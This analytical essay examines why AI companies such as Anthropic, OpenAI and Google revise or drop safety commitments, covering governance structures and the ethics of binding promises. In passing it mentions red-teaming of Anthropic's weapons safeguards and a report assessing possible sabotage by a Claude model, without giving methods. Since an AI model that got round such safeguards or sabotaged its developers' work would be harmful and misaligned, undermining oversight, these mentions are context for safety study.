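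Anthropic has amended the policy four more times. According to its list of versions, it added a statement in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Later that month, it gave the trust that helps govern the company a say in external reviews. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### Karnofsky's case against the mast

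Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast", but he thinks the policy should never have worked that way. A rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise it gets in the way of doing what is right. AI changes so fast that he has little confidence anyone can write the right promise years ahead.

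Karnofsky gives examples of both results. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes it would not have done so without something like the policy. He is less sure about security. To meet ASL-3, staff worked hard on a few measures against theft of the weights, such as limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected dull, general improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

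He also thinks the promise put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to find that its models lacked the capabilities that would put them over the higher thresholds. If it declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to pause or slow down, which he thought could damage the company badly and do the public little good. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the pressure gone.

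Ulysses could rely on his crew to decide when the ship was out of earshot, but Anthropic had to judge for itself whether its models were dangerous, knowing that a yes would tighten its own restrictions. Karnofsky's solution was to loosen the commitments. Anthropic could instead have asked outsiders to make the judgment. Karnofsky was cautious about external review because he considered it untested, and because an unfair reviewer could do damage that would be hard to answer in public. Version 3.0 therefore required it only for extremely capable models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so external review was more practical than it had seemed in February.

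### The critics' replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his post, replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. He wrote that they had said this when he accused the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. Some had also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

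Habryka quoted the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Hubinger replied that he was only describing the conditions and never said they would not change. That is a fair reading of his words, but they would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic would pause.

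Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, largely agrees with the critics about the past. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that the policy's first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He adds that the policy played some role in recruiting people worried about safety.

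Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. He also thinks a promise isn't binding if its maker can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep, so Anthropic should stop calling such promises "commitments" and say instead what it "intends" to do.

The objection goes too far as a claim about the whole policy. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards partly because the policy required them, and Karnofsky says he spent about a year getting the policy changed. The objection is stronger against the promise to pause. The more a pause would harm Anthropic, the more reason it had to amend the policy first, so the promise was weakest in the cases it was meant for.

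The waiver rule also counts against the company. If Anthropic made a promise to the public, the public, or at least the people who relied on the promise, had the power to release Anthropic from it. Some of those people relied on it when they took jobs at Anthropic or stopped criticising the company, and nobody asked them for a release. Anthropic can answer that it only promised to follow a policy it was free to amend. The published text supports that answer, but much of what Anthropic's staff told people does not.

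Williams and Freund were at first rather hostile to the revision but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave less careful companies in the lead. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, since they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they also expect the change to make the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress, and that it could at least have promised minimum spending on safety.

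### Judgement bent by competition

The people who wrote the 2023 policy might have feared that competition would one day lead Anthropic to make judgments that were poor by its own standards. That would be a loss of reason, though a much slower one than getting drunk.

Anthropic relaxed several requirements around the time it had to meet them. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In late February 2026, it abolished the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the possibility was getting harder to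 rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Each of these decisions has an innocent explanation. Three days hardly matter, longer intervals may allow better tests, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it thought the policy did not require one. If the original requirements were too strict, they would have needed relaxing anyway. Still, Karnofsky's own account of the pressure inside the company makes a less innocent reading hard to dismiss.

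METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside check on the company's judgement, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic no longer promised to pause, so the prospect of having to pause cannot explain why it might have been slow to notice.

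*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days after that review, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models could do. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once such findings no longer required it to stop, and the declaration is some evidence for this. He had also written that crossing the nearest equivalent threshold in the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. The new definition is broader because it counts expected progress, but Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

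It is hard to say what would count as bad judgement here, because competition can also be a good reason to revise a commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may have been right that a pause would only help less careful companies, or he may have accepted that argument easily because a pause would have hurt his company badly. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Kaplan himself might not know. The drunk man in the birthday example can tell us he judged badly once he is sober, but Anthropic is still under the competitive pressure that may have distorted its judgement.

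Outsiders also lack much of the technical evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### Better judgement about the same aims

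Karnofsky says the revision came mainly from learning about design flaws. On this reading, Anthropic still wanted to prevent a catastrophe but had learned that its first plan was a poor way to do so. This is the new-information case from the earlier sections.

The company clearly learned some things. It activated ASL-3 because it could not show that the biological risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In 2023, Anthropic had expected a threshold to be a line that everyone could see a model cross. There is also some support for Karnofsky's belief that staff work best towards ambitious but achievable goals. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap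 Updates*, it achieved this in October, nearly three months early. But the company chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, and the goal did not require it to delay a model.

Other parts of the explanation were not new. Karnofsky says he never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea, and that his pessimism about regulation was not recent. Habryka says he had warned for years that Anthropic could not meet the security standard it implied for ASL-4. A company that abandons a plan because of something its critics told it at the start has improved its judgement, but should have done so before using the plan to reassure them.

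It also matters whose judgement improved. Karnofsky did not reverse himself, since he had expected the policy to change a great deal. The employees who told Habryka about the mast either changed their minds or had their position reversed by their employer. A company's earlier self is many people, who may have understood the same document differently. Outsiders can read the document, but they cannot find out what most of its authors thought they were agreeing to. They also cannot see the private paper in which Karnofsky has set out when he would favour a unilateral pause, which would show how much of the original aim he has kept.

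### Changed values

Anthropic has changed the wording of its aim, though nobody there says that the company cares less about catastrophe than it did. In 2025, it promised measures that would keep the risks from its models "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large, and argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society.

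Whether this is a change of values depends on why someone supported the old promise. Suppose an employee in 2023 believed that she must never help build something that might kill millions of people, even if a rival was going to build it anyway. To accept version 3.0, she would have to give up that principle. A colleague who simply wanted as few people as possible to die could also have supported the 2023 text, but he could accept the new policy without changing his values if he agreed that a pause would not help. Karnofsky plainly thinks like the colleague. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that critics of the revision tend to talk about promises and duties, while its defenders talk about consequences.

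Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 counts against the cruder suspicion that the company now cares more about money. It took two steps that no published rule required. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Karnofsky does say that safety measures should achieve as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", but he also says that he does not value business goals for their own sake.

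Six weeks is short, though, and may not meet the condition Mowshowitz set in April. He promised to admit that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders will learn whether that is true only if the situation arises. They would also have trouble noticing a gradual change of values, since leaders whose values had changed might sincerely have given the same explanation for version 3.0.

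### Changed circumstances

Hopes for AI regulation were high in 2023, when well-known scientists had just begun to warn publicly about catastrophe and the British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety. By early 2026, the US federal government was mainly interested in staying ahead in AI. Anthropic had also expected to need help from governments with its strongest safeguards, and had not received it.

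Some conditions had improved. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to publish them. Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the less careful developers would set the pace. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it looks likely enough to prepare for.

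Rivals' failure to cooperate was not a new circumstance, because Anthropic had already prepared for it with the escape clause. In the second version, Anthropic said that if rivals went ahead without equivalent safeguards, it would acknowledge the risk and press the government to act. It replaced this clause without ever using it. Karnofsky argues that using it would not have caused the useful alarm people imagine, because the evidence of danger would still have been unclear. He may be right, but that is a judgement about how well the clause would work, so it belongs with the previous section's lessons about design.

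Outsiders cannot tell what other companies would have done if Anthropic had paused. Anthropic cannot tell very well either, and Karnofsky admits that the company knows little about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic's view of the best course also changed again quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that events since about the summer had helped convince him that companies must slow down.

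Of the four readings, better judgement best explains why Anthropic gave up its old thresholds and its plans for ASL-4. It explains less well why the company did not retain a narrower commitment to pause, or let an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Competitive pressure could explain both omissions. The evidence for changed values is the weakest, but that reading would also be the hardest for outsiders to confirm if it were true.

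### What the authors could have written in 2023

If Anthropic had mainly feared bad judgement under pressure, it could have given an outside evaluator the power to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would also have relieved the pressure Karnofsky describes, since staff would no longer have had to announce the finding that stopped their own work. Anthropic could also have added a waiting period for any amendment that weakened a safeguard, like the two weeks at the Denver clinic. But a delay works best against a craving that passes. Karnofsky argued for version 3.0 for about a year before it took effect, so a six-month wait would probably have changed nothing.

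If the people who wrote the policy had expected to learn, they could have fixed the purpose of each safeguard and left the method open. For instance, they might have promised to stop criminal gangs from stealing a model's weights, while letting the company replace any security measure with an equally effective one. This wording would have helped with the limits on outgoing data, but not with ASL-4, where the purpose itself was unachievable. For those higher levels, they could have written that they were describing hopes. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

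If Anthropic had feared that its leaders' values would change, it would have needed to make its promise to somebody else. It could have signed a contract giving other developers or a public body the right to go to court to demand a pause. Like the Russian heir's peasants, they would then have had their own claim, which they could enforce or give up no matter how the leaders' values had changed.

To allow for changed circumstances, Anthropic could have stated its conditions prominently at the start, for example that it would pause only if its leading rivals did the same. Mowshowitz thinks that a company whose commitment depends on others should say so. The promise would have been less impressive, but fewer people would have relied on it by mistake. METR's original proposal included an exception of this kind, but a company that used it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that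 its work was no longer safe.

If a safety policy lets a company abandon its commitments when circumstances change, a company under pressure would try to use that exit by claiming that they had changed, much as Coleridge told his hired man that there was an emergency. To prevent this while still allowing for real changes, the people who wrote Anthropic's policy in 2023 would have needed someone outside the company to decide whether circumstances had changed. They would have struggled to name a suitable organisation, since Karnofsky was still working out in February 2026 which ones could be trusted even to review a Risk Report.

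## Future leaders of AI companies: worse judgement, new values or new people

Many of the people who wrote Anthropic's safety policy were still in charge when the company revised it in 2026. A company that makes longer-term commitments also has to plan for leaders who never agreed to them.

Suppose the founders of an AI company promise never to release a model that outside testers consider dangerous. Ten years later, the testers reject a model and the company releases it anyway. This could happen in several ways:

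- The founders still run the company and still think such a release would be wrong. But a rival is about to overtake them, and after a month of bad sleep they persuade themselves that the testers made a mistake.
- The founders still run the company, but they have calmly concluded that getting the benefits of AI sooner matters more than avoiding the danger.
- The founders have left, and their successors never believed in the promise.

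The exhausted founders are like Ulysses. They still have the aim that led them to make the promise, so anyone who stops the release helps them by their own standards. The founders with new convictions are more like the Russian heir. Founders who have become rich could be like either. If money distorts their view of the evidence, they are judging badly, but if they now sincerely care more about the company's success than about its original purpose, their values have changed.

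The successors differ from both Ulysses and the heir because the founders' promise restricts people other than themselves. Partly for this reason, Elster withdrew his suggestion that constitutions are a form of self-binding. Franklin-Hall's principle doesn't help the founders either, since values that a successor never held cannot "remain attributable" to her. Treating the company as a single agent throughout doesn't help much, because even if a person is like a state, as Korsgaard suggests, a new government may repeal its predecessor's laws.

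Founders can still justify some restrictions on their successors. A woman who agrees to run an animal sanctuary can't turn it into a slaughterhouse just because her values differ from its founders', even if she is wiser than they were, because she accepted a job with a purpose attached. But this only explains why she should respect the purpose while she holds the job. It doesn't show that the purpose is good, or that nobody should ever be able to change it.

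### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes how control is divided between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A separate company belonging to seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against both its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

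The trust dates from 2023 and was to gain its power over the board gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a post by lawyers who helped to design it. The trust now chooses four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

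The board's nominating committee can challenge one of those four choices. It can refuse to approve the trust's candidate for one designated seat, or the trust's removal of that director without an accusation of misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as a check on the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on the committee. A founder can therefore help decide whether to contest the trust's choice.

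The founders' votes come from a single share with no economic value. Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it. If they cannot reach a majority, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this vote. The vote ends once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, so no one annual election could replace all the directors.

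The trust's power has no end date, but it isn't necessarily permanent. Before the listing, the company's certificate required the trust's own consent, as well as large majorities of shareholders, to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement governing the trust was not public and may have contained another way to dissolve it. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share to pass to someone with no commitment to its mission, though the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. The company wants such arrangements to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

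### What the structure protects against

The founders' vote protects the company well against pressure from investors. If shareholders demanded that Anthropic release a model before its safeguards were ready, they could not outvote the founders. But the vote doesn't protect against pressure from competition, which affects all seven founders at once. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the development of better AI. Ulysses' crew could hold him to his order because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens, but none of the founders is similarly shielded from the pressure to compete.

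The trustees are better placed to resist, because they don't profit from a release. They would still have to find out about it in time and get the board to act. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. One of the trust's four board seats had also been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force in early October.

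The founders' vote is weaker protection against a change in their own values. One founder who loses interest in safety needs three others to agree, but four who lose interest can decide the vote. The vote is hardly self-binding by Elster's conditions, since it restricts investors and leaves the founders as free as before. The trust is a better example of self-binding, because the founders gave up the power to choose most of their board. Directors appointed by the trust could dismiss a chief executive who no longer cared about catastrophe.

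If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, its protection depends on the employees. Founders whose values had changed could not overrule the trust while the employees still supported it, but they would meet much less resistance if the employees' values had changed too.

The trust should also outlast the founders, which makes it the main safeguard against successors with different values. But its trustees also change. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own replacements, so a few appointments could change the trust's values. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

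The company's stated purpose would restrain new trustees only loosely. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A future board might sincerely believe that humanity benefits most from the fastest possible progress. That leeway would be useful if the founders turned out to be wrong about the risks, but it also means that they have not bound their successors to their own view of those risks.

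| | Founders under pressure | Founders with new values | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 50.1% vote | Resists investors but not competition | Stops one founder, but not four who agree | Ends when too few founders remain |
| Trust's power over the board | Trustees have no financial stake, but do not run the company | Can replace most directors, unless founders and employees overrule it | Continues, but trustees choose their own successors |
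| Public benefit purpose | Lets directors put safety before profit | Leaves room for a new idea of what benefits humanity | Applies to them, but they interpret it |

### OpenAI's Charter and restructuring

OpenAI was a non-profit when it published its Charter in April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

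The promise could restrain leaders who still believed in it but were tempted to keep racing. It would do little to restrain leaders with new values, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values. Those leaders could keep the Charter unchanged and still decide that no rival qualified.

The non-profit's board could also dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a board can have a clear legal power and still be unable to make its decision last. It does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, because an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety.

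In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed this power. The memorandum also allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

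Under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can overrule that decision without dismissing anyone. This power is more definite than any that Anthropic's trustees have, and it is suited to guarding against bad judgement under pressure. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he is not also responsible for the commercial company.

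Many of the foundation's other directors do sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. But she says that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Their values could change along with those of the executives they oversee. The foundation could replace executives who abandoned the mission, but only if its own directors still believed in that mission.

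### Google's pledge on weapons

Google abandoned a published value without a change of chief executive. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then published AI principles in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed these promises in February 2025, when Pichai was still in charge.

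Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles in a company blog post. They wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was taking place in an increasingly complex political landscape. They thought that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

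These are mostly claims about changed circumstances. As with Anthropic's revision, they might persuade someone who had supported the pledge for its consequences, but not someone who thought it wrong to help build weapons at all. Defence contracts had also become more attractive. Google had made the pledge on its own authority, so it didn't have to convince anyone outside the company that its reasons were good. The same was true of "Don't Be Evil", the motto in its 2004 prospectus, which ABC News notes was never legally binding.

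### When the people who object leave

An organisation's values can also change even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 would rather delay a model than release it with doubtful safeguards. In one year, 30% of these cautious employees leave, compared with 10% of the others. The company hires 180 replacements, a fifth of whom are cautious, so the number of cautious employees falls to 316. If the same rates hold the next year, it falls to about 254. In this invented example, turnover alone reduces the cautious share of the company from 40% to about 25% in two years.

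Anthropic began this way, when its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports the resignation and a response of sorts from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk.

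David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, but said that talking to METR was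 part of the job. The three feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule, and the dismissals are not evidence that its leaders care less about safety. But the company still has three fewer safety researchers, and those who remain may have become more careful about what they tell outsiders. If the three researchers are right, OpenAI dismissed them for doing what its safety commitments required. A few departures can't show that either company's workforce has become less cautious overall, since that also depends on whom it hires.

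Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) the day before OpenAI announced the dismissals. People who leave can speak more freely and stop contributing to work they consider reckless. But if many of them follow this advice, the companies will have fewer employees who would object to a dangerous release. At Anthropic, employees who leave would also give up a say in any dispute over the trust's designated director. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much a united workforce can achieve, though they used their power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had removed.

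Whether a cautious employee should stay therefore depends on how much influence she has. A researcher who can delay a model gives up more by leaving than one whose warnings nobody reads. Rules that founders write to control future executives won't prevent this kind of change, because it happens through hundreds of separate decisions to hire, dismiss or resign.

### Who can release a company from its promise

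Founders have little authority over successors merely because they came first. But perhaps successors must keep a company's promises for the sake of the people who received them, just as the Russian heir would have had to keep a promise to his peasants. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it.
2. An AI company that publicly commits itself to a safeguard makes a promise to the public.
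3. The promise belongs to the company, so it survives a change of leaders, as the company's debts do.
4. New leaders therefore need a release from the public before they can drop the safeguard.
5. Having different values from the founders does not give them that release.

The argument has an advantage over any that relies on the founders' authority, because it also works when the founders were wrong. Suppose they promised the public that no government would ever inspect their models, and their successors think this is dangerous. If the founders had authority over their successors, the company would have to keep inspectors out. Under this argument, the public could release the company from the promise, for instance by electing a legislature that requires inspections.

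Step 3 is fairly secure. A company must repay a bank loan even if its new chief executive would never have borrowed the money. Few people would lend to companies, or work for them, if every change of management cancelled what they were owed. Parfit's doubts about whether a later self inherits commitments don't apply here, because a company can remain the same debtor no matter how little its old and new managers have in common.

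Step 4 is harder to apply because somebody has to speak for the public. If the company made a separate promise to each person, one person's refusal could block any change, including one that made everybody safer. Anthropic, for example, could not have replaced a badly designed test if one person had objected. If the promise was to the public as a whole, some representative must be able to release the company from it. An elected government is the obvious candidate, but it might do so because it wants to win a race with another country. It also doesn't represent people elsewhere who would suffer in a catastrophe.

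The law provides a representative in some cases. In the United States, state attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf, so California's attorney general could negotiate with OpenAI over its restructuring. A private person has more difficulty enforcing a charity's mission. Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI, sued to hold it to its original one. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the planned restructuring while the case continued, partly because it was unclear whether Musk's early exchanges with the founders amounted to a binding agreement. This preliminary ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had made him a promise.

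Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty of such a corporation's directors to balance competing interests. Members of the public who own no shares cannot sue, even though the corporation exists partly for their benefit.

A company might also deny step 2 on the grounds that a voluntary policy is not a promise. Someone who says she intends to go running tomorrow can stay in bed without wronging anybody. Google said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, and Anthropic reserved the right to amend its safety policy. A reader who knew this had less reason to count on either company.

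But a right to amend does not always make a commitment empty. If a hospital promises to keep patients' records private but reserves the right to update its privacy policy, it may use that right to change its encryption. Patients would rightly feel cheated if the hospital used the same right to sell their records. What a company has promised depends on both the policy's wording and what the company led people to expect.

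The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to deal with the doubtful cases. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that even without making a promise, people who lead others to form expectations must take care not to mislead them. If the others stand to lose by relying on them, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, such as giving a timely warning. Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job because Google had ruled out work on weapons. She may have no right to stop the company from changing its mind, but she could fairly complain if her manager moved her to a weapons project without notice.

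New leaders who inherit a voluntary policy would then be free to drop it, but they would have to announce the change before acting, explain their reasons and give people who had relied on the policy time to respond. If the founders want more, they need to make the promise to somebody who can enforce it. OpenAI's memorandum with the attorney general comes closer to this than its promise to help a rival build AGI, because future leaders who want to take away the safety committee's power to halt a release will have to deal with an official they did not appoint.
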